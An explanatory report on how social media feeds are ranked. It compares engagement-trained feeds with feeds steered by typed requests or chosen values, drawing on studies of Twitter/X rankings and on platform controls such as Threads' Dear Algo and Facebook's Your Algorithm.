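# Do recommendation feeds steered in plain language serve users better than feeds trained on engagement?

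## How feeds are ranked and how words can change the ranking

A recommendation feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that a social media service assembles for each user. Most users have more posts waiting than they could look at in one sitting, so the service has to decide which to show first. For years, services have usually used software to estimate how likely the user is to click on, watch, like, reply to or share each post, and put the posts with the highest estimates at the top. A feed that works mainly this way is an *engagement-trained feed*. Since late 2025, several large platforms have also let users say in ordinary words what they want more or less of, and researchers have built experimental feeds that follow such requests. A feed whose ranking changes in response to these requests is a *language-steerable feed*.

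How much a typed request can change a feed depends on where the request enters the system, so it helps to follow a post from the platform's collection to the user's screen.

### The path of a post

The platform starts by gathering posts it might show, a step called *candidate sourcing*. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, gathers recent posts from a Facebook user's friends, groups and followed Pages. For suggestions from strangers, it draws on a portion of the public content on Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. X, formerly Twitter, also separates the two kinds of posts. *x algorithm*, a copy of the notes X published with its ranking code, lists one component that supplies posts from followed accounts and another that looks for posts across the whole network.

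Platforms have too many items to examine each one closely. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a lightweight model first selects roughly 10 to 100 reels, and only those go to the fuller prediction models. A reel that isn't selected cannot appear, even if the fuller models would have scored it highly.

The next step is scoring. Meta says Facebook's main feed has more than 100 prediction models, which estimate, for example, how long the user will look at a post and whether they will comment on it or share it. For suggested posts, they also estimate whether the user will take a screenshot, join a group or click the "X" on the post. The inputs are mostly records of past behaviour. For the screenshot estimate, they include the posts the user has taken screenshots of in the last 180 days.

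A formula then turns the estimates into one number. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, a paper on adding typed requests to ordinary recommenders, give the standard form as a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁ f₁(u, i) + w₂ f₂(u, i) + w₃ f₃(u, i) + …

Here u is the user, i is the post, each f is an estimate such as the chance of a like, and each w is the weight the platform gives that estimate. If a like had a weight of 1 and a reply had a weight of 10, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply would score 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The reply would add more to the score than the like, despite being much less likely. X's formula combines 18 probabilities and one further measure, and four of the weights are negative, so a post loses points if it is likely to make the user block somebody, as codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, explains.

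Platforms typically choose the weights through A/B tests, experiments that give a random group of users a changed product and compare them with users of the existing one. They also change the weights often. Twitter updated its file of weights once between first publishing its ranking code and the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the weights in *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us*.

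After scoring posts, the system usually does some *reranking*, which means reordering the posts it has already selected. X ranks an author's later posts lower when that author appears several times, and it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a factor such as 0.7. Facebook spaces out posts from the same group or Page, then mixes in recommended posts and finally advertisements. Researchers outside the platforms often work at this stage because they can reorder the posts in a user's feed but cannot access the pool of posts the platform chose them from.

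Feed ranking also uses signals other than engagement, such as survey answers. Facebook asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and trains a model on the answers. In January 2026 Meta described a similar survey for Facebook Reels, which asks viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta's reason was that watch time and likes failed to capture what people want to see. But few people answer surveys, while nearly everyone clicks, and Carroll and colleagues say the sparsity of survey answers is what limits how far platforms use such signals.

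### Where a request enters the score

A typed request fits awkwardly into this machinery. The formula scores one post at a time, while a request such as "funny posts, but nothing mean" covers thousands of posts at once. Carroll and colleagues bridge the gap with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model judges how satisfied a user who had made that request would be with a particular post. This gives every post one more number, its match with the request, and the number enters the sum with a weight of its own:

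new score = old score + w × match

The same thing is easier to see as a blend:

final score = α × match with the request + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

"Predicted engagement" stands for the entire old score, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The two versions rank posts in the same order when α = w / (1 + w), because dividing every post's score by 1 + w doesn't change their order. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the feed from ranking only by predicted engagement to ranking only by the request.

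Suppose a user types "less political arguing, more about birds", and the feed has to choose which of two posts to show first. Post A is a furious thread about an election, with predicted engagement of 0.9 and a match to the request of 0.1. Post B is a long piece on migrating cranes, with predicted engagement of 0.4 and a match of 0.8.

| | Post A (election) | Post B (cranes) | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
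| α = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48 | A |
| α = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 | B |

The two scores are equal at α = 5/12, or about 0.42. Below that, the election thread still ranks first, even though the user has typed a clear request and the software has interpreted it correctly. The platform sets α, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it could easily let the user choose the value. If the platform instead tunes α by A/B test, like its other weights, the result will depend on which outcome the company tracks. A company that looked only at viewing time would keep α low whenever following requests reduced viewing time, even if users liked the new feed better.

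Adding the two scores also handles requests to "never" show something poorly. A post that violates such a request has a match of 0 but still gets points for predicted engagement. With α = 0.6, a forbidden post with predicted engagement of 0.95 scores 0.38, so it ranks above a permitted post with a match of 0.5 and predicted engagement of 0.1, which scores 0.34. To enforce an exclusion, the system needs a filter that removes every post below some level of match. Carroll and colleagues mention such filters as an alternative to the sum. They also found that blending the raw scores worked worse than ranking the items separately on each measure and blending the two rankings, probably because the two sets of scores were spread out so differently.

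No value of α can lift a post that candidate sourcing never found. If the pool holds fifty posts and none is about birds, a reranker can push the election thread down but cannot replace it with a post about birds. This is a reason to let requests influence the search for candidates too. Such a system is harder to build because there may be billions of items, and it is impractical to run a language model on each one every time a user types a request.

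### What the platforms now offer

Users could adjust their feeds with buttons long before they could do so by typing requests. On Facebook, pressing "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily raises or lowers the score of a post and of others like it. Meta also has a model that predicts how likely a user is to press "Show more". Carroll and colleagues cite research finding that people rarely use such controls and that the controls often do little. In *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, Slachmuijlder describes a case from a 2023 Panoptykon Foundation report in which Facebook kept showing distressing medical posts to a user with health anxiety who had asked more than 100 times to see fewer of them.

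In 2024, TikTok added Manage Topics, a set of sliders for broad topics such as sport and travel. In 2025 it added keyword filters that also catch related words, so blocking "remodeling" also blocks "renovation", according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026). Instagram began testing Your Algorithm, an editable list of the interests the app has inferred, with a small group in October 2025. Social Media Today reported that the feature reached all US users of Reels, the short-video feed, in December. The list reached the main feed in June 2026, but users could not ask for more posts from the accounts they follow, according to Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026).

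Threads, Meta's text-based rival to X, let users make requests in whole sentences. With Dear Algo, released in February 2026, a user writes a public post that begins with those two words and describes what they want to see. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that the feature launched first in four markets and that requests expired after three days. Your Algo followed on 16 June 2026, making requests private and letting users choose whether they last one, three or seven days.

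Facebook added typed controls to its main feed and Reels on 13 October 2026. Users can type into a chatbot prompt, and after they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may ask what exactly they liked or disliked (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Meta promised that recommendations would adapt within the same session, in a post quoted by Sunil (2026, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). In notes published in November on how the feature works, Meta's engineers said that a newly added interest gets extra weight only for a limited period (reported in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*).

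Less is documented about other platforms. Slachmuijlder reports that, around the time of the first Instagram launch, YouTube was testing a prompt called Your Custom Feed, where users could type what they wanted more or less of. Elon Musk, the owner of X, had announced that users would be able to ask the chatbot Grok to adjust their X timelines.

Trattner (2026) notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta says it combines users' instructions with its existing signals. In the terms used above, α is strictly between 0 and 1, and the extra weight for a new interest fades over time. A decent reason for combining them is that people put only a small part of what they like into words, so a feed built on one typed sentence would have to infer the rest from behaviour. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, accepts that softer requests can work like this but objects to treating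 every instruction as one more signal. Requests to show less of a topic, pause it for a month or exclude it until further notice are different, and a user who has asked for a pause should not lose it by reading one related article. TikTok says that its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely.

### Inferred, stated and reflective preferences

The two halves of the blended score are based on two ways of finding out what somebody wants. An *inferred preference* is what a system concludes from a person's behaviour; economists call it a revealed preference. A *stated preference*, or articulated preference, is what the person says they want, either in answer to a question or as an instruction.

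Trattner gives an example of how engagement can differ from what a person wants. A friend is being tested for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read everything about it. The results are reassuring and you lose interest, but your feed may keep showing you posts about the illness because you read so many before. A person may also finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true, and watch time looks much the same in each case.

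Stated preferences can be unreliable too, since people forget things, exaggerate, or ask for what they think they ought to like. A third term, *reflective preference*, describes what a person wants after considering their goals and how they have been using the feed. Carroll and colleagues mention a user who would like long, thoughtful history videos but has seldom watched any. If the user would still want them after an honest look at how they spend their evenings, typing the request brings their stated preference into line with their reflective one. But they might not, and the software can't tell from the wording whether a request is considered or was typed in irritation after a bad day. Researchers have built formal models of people whose preferences conflict in this way, but to learn someone's reflective preference, an experimenter generally has to get them to stop and think first.

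### Four meanings of "better"

The claim that a steerable feed serves users better can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

- The feed follows the request. Researchers compare what the system delivers with and without the request. The size of the change is the feed's *steerability*. A feed can do very well here with a request that the user will regret.
- Users rate the posts higher. This takes a survey, such as Facebook's question about whether a post was worth the user's time. The answers usually concern single posts or a single session.
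- Users keep using the feed. Platforms read this from their own logs, as time spent or return visits, and it is the meaning with money attached. Ammon News describes customisable feeds as a way for social media companies to boost engagement.
- Users' lives go better. Here the outcome lies outside the app: mood, mental health, how people get on with others. Researchers have to follow people for longer, and they often express effects in standard deviations (σ), a measure of how much people differ on the outcome.

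A feed can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Suppose the bird lover's request moves the cranes to the top, and the user rates the new posts highly but opens the app half as often. The platform's logs would record a loss. The user could be better off if the missing visits had been spent arguing with strangers, or the feed could have become pleasant but boring. Neither the logs nor the ratings can show which happened. Trattner makes a similar distinction about his proposed tests, which would check whether an excluded topic comes back too early or whether "show less" shows less. Passing them would prove that the controls work as promised, but claims about mental health would still need separate evidence.

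## Ranking Twitter posts by what users said they wanted

Hostile political posts tend to attract replies and shares, so feeds trained on engagement may spread them. A feed can also fill up with them because its user follows hostile people. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to know what the same person would have seen without the ranking software and whether that person wanted the posts the software picked.

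In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of evidence from 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses. They used the participants' answers to build a third feed, which ranked posts by what each user had said they wanted.

Users in the study judged tweets one at a time and never typed a request. The results therefore bear on whether stated preferences are a good basis for ranking, but not on how well software can follow plain-language instructions.

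### Two timelines from the same account

The researchers recruited people through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to join studies. Participants had to be adults in the United States who used the Chrome browser, visited Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They could take part once in each of four short waves between 11 and 27 February. Of the 806 people who took part, 359 did so only once and 169 took part in all four waves.

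Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) had already posted a version of the paper under the same title, with a supplement containing the questions and raw figures. Across the four waves, people consented to take part 2,504 times. Technical failures, dropouts and failed attention checks reduced this to 1,730 usable sets of answers. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. In the sample, 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of the Twitter users in a large 2020 election survey.

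Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets from their algorithmic timeline. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed. This chronological timeline served as the baseline. The researchers left out advertisements, shuffled the two lists together and showed each participant the tweets one by one.

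For every tweet, participants rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how strongly the tweet made them feel each emotion. They also said whether the tweet was about a political or social issue. If it was, they placed it on a scale from far left to far right and said whether the author was expressing anger, frustration or hostility towards the left or the right. They reported whether it made them feel better or worse about people on each side. The last question was whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" this one when they used Twitter, and they could answer yes, no or indifferent.

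To estimate the algorithm's effect on an outcome, the researchers took each person's average answer for the algorithmic tweets and subtracted their average for the chronological ones. They then averaged these differences over all participants and divided by a standard deviation:

effect = (algorithmic average − chronological average) / σ

Here σ measures how much readers' average scores on the chronological timeline differed from one another. For example, the anger readers saw in tweets was about 0.19 points higher on a 0-to-4 scale in the algorithmic timeline. Since σ was about 0.40, the effect was 0.47σ. The difference on the screen is smaller than that figure can make it sound. Readers saw at least slight anger in 18% of chronological tweets and 26% of algorithmic ones, which is less than one extra angry tweet in ten.

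### Angrier tweets that users wanted about as much

Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm increased anger more than any other emotion expressed in the tweets users saw. The tweets it selected also expressed more sadness (0.22σ) and anxiety (0.23σ), with no clear change in happiness. Among political tweets alone, it increased expressed anger by 0.75σ. Its selections were more partisan (further from the political centre in either direction) and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24σ each.

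The readers' own feelings changed less. They felt angrier (0.27σ) when reading the algorithm's tweets, and slightly sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier (0.12σ). The researchers had predicted more happiness and less of the other three emotions, reasoning that platforms test whether their rankings bring users back, and that people return to things that make them feel good. This prediction was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data didn't support. After reading the algorithm's tweets, people also felt worse about the other political side (−0.17σ) and a little better about their own (0.08σ).

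Readers may misjudge how angry an author is, especially one they disagree with. As a check, the researchers asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 the same questions about the tweets' tone and politics. The results were similar, though GPT-4 rated the political tweets the algorithm picked as even angrier than readers did.

Participants said they wanted to see 64.8% of the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose and 62.6% of those in the chronological feed, a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations. They rejected about 13% of each. Twitter had found in internal A/B tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. If those tests are right, the algorithm was much better at holding people's attention than at finding tweets they said they wanted.

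For political tweets, the chronological timeline did better by users' own account. Participants rejected 22% of the political tweets in the algorithmic timeline and 16% of those in the chronological one, and overall the algorithm lowered how much they wanted the political tweets they saw by 0.18 standard deviations. This is evidence that the algorithm picked political tweets badly, although participants still wanted 56% of the ones it picked.

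The order of the questions may have affected these answers. People said whether they wanted a political tweet only after judging whether it was hostile and how it made them feel about each side. This may have helped them answer more thoughtfully, or it may have made them reluctant to admit that they enjoyed a hostile tweet. The questions were the same for both timelines, but the algorithm's political tweets were more often hostile, so any such reluctance would have counted against the algorithm more often.

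### A timeline built from the answers

To see what ranking by stated preference might do, the researchers gave each tweet a score of 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want them. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets for each user and broke ties at random. They hadn't registered this analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

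The paper describes a pool of about twenty tweets per user, but an average of 2.35 tweets appeared in both timelines, so the pool held about eighteen distinct tweets. Users wanted nearly two-thirds of these, or about eleven. For a typical user, the new timeline was therefore close to a random selection of ten tweets from the ones they wanted.

The researchers also made a variant to address a problem described below. It used the same scores but took half a point off any tweet the reader had marked as hostile to the other side. The table shows each timeline's effects relative to the chronological one, in standard deviations.

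| Outcome | Twitter's algorithm | Stated preference | Stated preference, less hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
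| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| Wanting tweets like these | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The large gain in the last row was inevitable because the researchers picked the tweets using the same answers they then measured, so the other rows are more informative. The timeline ranked by stated preference was much less angry and partisan than Twitter's, and readers had felt happier reading its tweets. It was still slightly angrier than the chronological timeline.

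Part of the improvement over Twitter's algorithm comes from the pool of tweets, though. Half the pool came from the calmer chronological timeline, so ten tweets drawn at random would have scored roughly midway between the two original timelines. For expressed anger, that would be about +0.24σ, compared with +0.47σ for Twitter's algorithm. Ranking by users' answers lowered it further, to +0.11σ, but mixing the two timelines would have produced about two-thirds of the total drop. For anger felt by readers, mixing would have produced more than three-quarters of the drop. A random draw would have left readers' view of the other side at about −0.09σ, so ranking by users' answers brought no improvement on that measure.

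For happiness, however, the stated-preference timeline reached +0.44σ, while a random draw would have given only about +0.06σ. When people said what they wanted, they seem to have mostly picked tweets they enjoyed and been much less consistent about rejecting tweets that made them angry.

### Less hostility, but mainly towards one's own side

The stated-preference timeline was less partisan than Twitter's almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both, making up 34% of political tweets in Twitter's timeline and 33% in the stated-preference one.

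The study found evidence that ranking by stated preference could strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold. The stated-preference timeline contained a larger share of political tweets from the reader's own side, and a smaller share from the other side, than either the algorithmic or the chronological timeline. Twitter's algorithm had the opposite effect for some users. Milli and colleagues report in the supplement that right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets in left-leaning users' chronological timelines and 16% in their algorithmic ones. The algorithm may have selected many of those extra tweets because they provoked people, so more contact with the other side was not necessarily pleasant or useful.

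This result differs from an earlier finding about Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. A possible explanation is that people favour their own race or religion partly by reflex and don't endorse the habit when asked, but do stand by their preference for their own political side. If so, asking people what they want will correct only the biases they would rather not have.

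The variant was meant to reduce hostility without overruling users' answers. A hostile tweet that the user wanted scored 0.5, still ranking above any tweet the user felt indifferent about. The penalty for hostility therefore only changed the order of tweets the user had rated equally. The variant cut the share of political tweets attacking the user's opponents from 33% to 17%, and the timeline satisfied stated preferences just as well. It also avoided the increase in tweets from the user's own side.

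Users lost so little under the variant because most had approved more tweets than the timeline had room for. A platform with thousands of candidate posts would have far more such ties, so it could probably remove a lot of hostility without showing anybody posts they didn't want. But the researchers chose this goal without users asking for it, and a platform that did the same would be ranking by its own judgement of what is good for public debate as well as by stated preference.

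### From eighteen tweets to a working feed

When the researchers ranked the stated-preference timeline, they already knew what each user thought of each tweet. A real platform has to predict this for posts the user hasn't seen, as some of the researchers later tried to do with CTRL-Rec, and prediction errors would shrink the gains.

The small pool of posts could bias the result in either direction. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil posts from political opponents, but that few such posts were in a pool half chosen for engagement. A larger pool might eliminate the echo-chamber effect. It could equally make the effect worse, since a platform could fill the whole feed with agreeable posts from the user's own side.

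Nobody scrolled through the new timeline, so the study cannot show whether people would have opened Twitter more or less often. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. They also cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds didn't reduce liking and sharing. Neither tested a feed ranked mainly by stated preference. Over a longer period, the people writing posts would also adapt to the new ranking.

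It's also unclear whether the feelings people reported after each tweet would last. In a longer experiment in the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. The choice of feed had no significant effect on users' wellbeing or on how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. So the small dislike of opponents that people report after reading a tweet may not build up into an effect that a survey can detect weeks later.

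But the algorithm did have political effects. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, while people who moved the other way showed no comparable shift. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because users began following conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them, and kept following them after switching it off. A chronological timeline therefore still partly reflects the algorithm's past recommendations, so the earlier audit may understate the algorithm's effects over the years.

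Another audit was more favorable to Twitter's ranking. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), 243 users spent a week on each timeline. The algorithmic timeline contained less news, but of higher quality, and engagement was higher. The researchers found little evidence that the algorithm amplified political content or hate speech. This conflicts less with the results of Milli and colleagues than it might seem to, because they also found about the same number of political tweets in both timelines. They did find more anger and partisan hostility in the algorithmic one, but most of that presumably falls well short of hate speech.

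February 2023 was also an unusual month to study Twitter. Tweets by Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous autumn, appeared 1,387 times in the participants' algorithmic timelines and 151 times in their chronological ones. The US president's account was the next most frequent in the algorithmic timelines, appearing 295 times. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. His tweets made up roughly 8% of those in the algorithmic timelines, so they could have affected some of the averages.

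The ranking system has changed a great deal since then. In January 2026, X released the code for a new version, which uses a model based on Grok to learn from each user's past likes, replies and shares, and no longer uses features hand-written by engineers (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). The 2023 effects may differ in size under this version. But X still ranks posts by predicted engagement, and there is some evidence that the mismatch lasted beyond February 2023. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch between X's ranking and users' stated values in feeds from autumn 2024.

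## Ranking X by the values users name

A user's values might help a platform predict which unseen posts that user will want. If a platform knew that a user cared a lot about tolerance and little about status, it could rank any new post by how strongly the post expresses each value. Overlapping teams of researchers, many of them at Stanford, have checked whether X's ranking agrees with its users' values and have built tools that let users set the values themselves.

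Most of this work uses a list of 19 "basic human values" from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle where neighbouring values tend to go together and those on opposite sides tend to conflict. They form four groups: self-transcendence (caring, tolerance, protecting nature), conservation (security, tradition, obeying rules), self-enhancement (achievement, power, wealth) and openness to change (independence, novelty).

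### What X picks from the accounts people follow

Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a survey about their values and installed a browser extension that copied posts from two feeds. "Following" shows posts from accounts the user follows, and "For You" is X's engagement-trained feed. The researchers treated posts from followed accounts as candidates for For You and looked at which were more likely to appear there. If posts about tradition were more likely to appear than other posts, they counted this as the algorithm amplifying tradition. This method leaves out posts in For You from accounts the user doesn't follow.

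Scoring the posts was hard because people disagree about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people rated 5,211 posts from real X feeds. Everyone who rated a post saying "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw equality in it and no one saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. The researchers therefore trained a language model on the ratings, then used a few ratings from each reader to adjust the model's scores for that reader. People agreed with the adjusted scores more than they agreed with one another. The 2024 audit used this scoring method.

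Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare a person's values with the algorithm's choices. It is +1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one list is the reverse of the other. The posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, at +0.30, with no difference between the parties. The values X amplified had a slightly negative correlation with users' own, at −0.15.

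| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X amplified (repeat study) | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values users thought X amplified | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Posts users liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

A correlation of −0.15 is weak. The algorithm also chose from posts that already leaned towards users' values, so its picks could still have agreed with those values overall, though less than a random selection would have.

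For Republicans the mismatch was close to zero, and the repeat study found a slight match. The values X favoured may be part of the reason. X gave the biggest boost to posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and held back posts about caring, dependability and concern for all people. Conservatives tend to put more weight on the first set and liberals on the second. The pattern also fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's algorithm moved some users towards conservative positions.

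### The part played by replies

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are another cause. In the 24 hours after the extension copied their feeds, participants liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Their replies had almost no correlation with their values, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. When a Democrat argues with a post about border security, the system may therefore show them more posts like it, which lead to more arguments.

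This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The records cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, so 6.8% would be about 65 replies, split between two parties. The study was observational, and the researchers say others still need to test the mechanism experimentally. The weight of 27 also dates from more than a year before they collected the feeds.

Some accounts of the study claimed more than its data supported. A news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper found the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up more than nine-tenths of users' actions.

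X has since begun to favour replies between people who know each other, a July change reported in Moon's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in August, in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He confirmed that the algorithm used to favour replies and that angry replies had brought people more of the posts that angered them. He said X had now multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this cut "ragebait" roughly tenfold. If so, much of the problem came from one weight, and X could fix it without asking anyone about their values. But Bier gave no data, and less ragebait doesn't necessarily mean a closer match with what users value.

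People may also like posts that don't match their values. Someone who cares deeply about equality may open X for football jokes. When Milli and colleagues asked users directly, they said they wanted the algorithm's tweets about as often as the chronological ones. Researchers have to let people try feeds shaped by their values to find out whether they want them.

### A feed scored by values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a way to do this with Schwartz's 19 values. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reads each post, including any images, and gives it a score from 0 to 6 on every value. The user sets a slider for each value, anywhere from −1 (show less) to +1 (show more). A post's total is a weighted sum, like the one platforms use for engagement:

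score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Here each v is the post's score on one value, and each w is the user's setting for that value. The formula has no term for predicted engagement, but engagement still matters because the posts are ones X has already selected for the user's For You feed.

Suppose a bird lover sets protecting nature to +1, caring to +0.5 and power to −0.5, and leaves everything else at zero.

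| Post | Nature | Caring | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on migrating cranes | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 + 0.5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Furious thread about a climate bill | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 + 1 − 1 = 6 |
| Boast about a promotion | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |

The boast ranks last, as the user wanted. But the angry thread ranks above the crane post because it expresses concern for nature more strongly. The user could look for another slider to push the thread down, but none of the 19 is labelled "arguments".

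Because the scores add up, posts that strongly express several values rank high, while a plain joke may score close to zero. In the researchers' tests, all 19 values became more prominent on average after reranking. A post scores 0 on a value if it is unrelated to that value or contradicts it, so turning tolerance up to +1 lifts tolerant posts but treats a bigoted post the same as an unrelated one.

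### Whether people could tell the difference

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. In March 2025, 141 X users filled in Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire. The researchers then ranked up to about 270 posts from each person's For You feed by one of that person's top values at a time. They showed the top 20 next to the top 20 in X's order, without labels, and asked which feed contained more of the value. Participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

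Some values were much easier to recognise in a feed than others. People identified feeds ranked by "caring" in 90% of trials, but did no better than chance with feeds ranked by "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting or harming others.

In July 2025, another 250 people set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. The rate didn't fall much further as people moved more sliders.

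These percentages overstate how often people recognised their feed, because they include correct guesses. If people who don't recognise their feed have a 50% chance of guessing correctly, the share of trials in which they do recognise it is twice the success rate minus 100%. That gives 52% for the first experiment, 45% for people who moved one slider and 23% for people who moved several. By this estimate, people who moved several sliders couldn't tell their own feed from X's in more than three-quarters of trials, even though they had chosen the settings minutes earlier and could earn a bonus for getting every answer right.

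Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the order of posts in the value-ranked feed had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1). Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's feed. The users' settings gave the largest boosts to posts about concern for others, followed by independence and novelty.

In these experiments, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested steerability but did not ask people which feed they preferred, so someone could immediately recognise the feed ranked for caring and still find it dull.

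### A library of 78 values

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) suspected that any single list of values would be too short, so in *Alexandria* they gathered 146 values from six sources, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a taxonomy of what Reddit communities care about and a set proposed for recommender systems. They dropped those that software couldn't judge from a single post, such as diversity of content across a feed. Then they merged values that often appeared in the same posts, which left 78.

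The browser extension Alexandria works on the live X website. It collects about 70 posts from the For You feed, and GPT-4o-mini rates each one 0, 1 or 2 on every value the user has chosen. The extension then reranks the posts by a weighted sum of these ratings, which takes five to ten seconds. It does this again when the user scrolls for more posts or changes a setting, so people can see what a choice does and correct it. One participant, whose first choices brought up a lot of political posts, worked out which values were probably responsible, lowered the weights on some of them and noticed a big difference.

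The researchers interviewed 12 people who first used one of the six lists and then the full library. Ten preferred the library, often because they could be more exact or because some of the extra values seemed more concrete. But everyone tried the library second, after some practice, so the order may have favored the library.

In a larger experiment, Kolluri and colleagues randomly gave 257 people either the full library or one of the six lists, and let them adjust their feeds for ten minutes. The 44 people with the library mostly asked for posts they could learn from. The values they turned up most often included "Knowledge, informativeness" (73%), "Usefulness" (57%) and "Wisdom" (55%). The extension had shown everyone five values at the start, and one of them was "Knowledge, informativeness" or something very close to it, which may have made people more likely to choose it. They most often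 turned down "Collectivism" and "Spam, Reposts, Bots" (43% each). Even the least popular value in the library, "Committing", attracted 32% of users.

The best evidence against short lists of values comes from people who had one. When asked what was missing, 84 of them named a value. Two researchers compared these answers with the library of 78 values and agreed that it covered 55 of them. One person had wanted "progressive values, human rights values, art and literature values", for which the library offered equality, tolerance and "A world of beauty". The library still lacked some values, such as wealth and queerness. Users who can describe what they want in their own words aren't limited to the values a researcher has thought of.

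A longer list also changed how people used the values on the short one. Users with the short list set "Equality" to an average of 0.50, compared with 0.07 for users with the library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the library's users replaced it with more specific values, such as compassion or broad-mindedness. If so, some choices from a short list are only the closest available match to what a person wants.

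### What a value leaves out

More people in the library group turned "A world at Peace" down (41%) than up (39%). They may have expected posts about peace to be about war, or just wanted less politics; it's unlikely that they were against peace. Someone can think a value is good and still want to see fewer posts about it.

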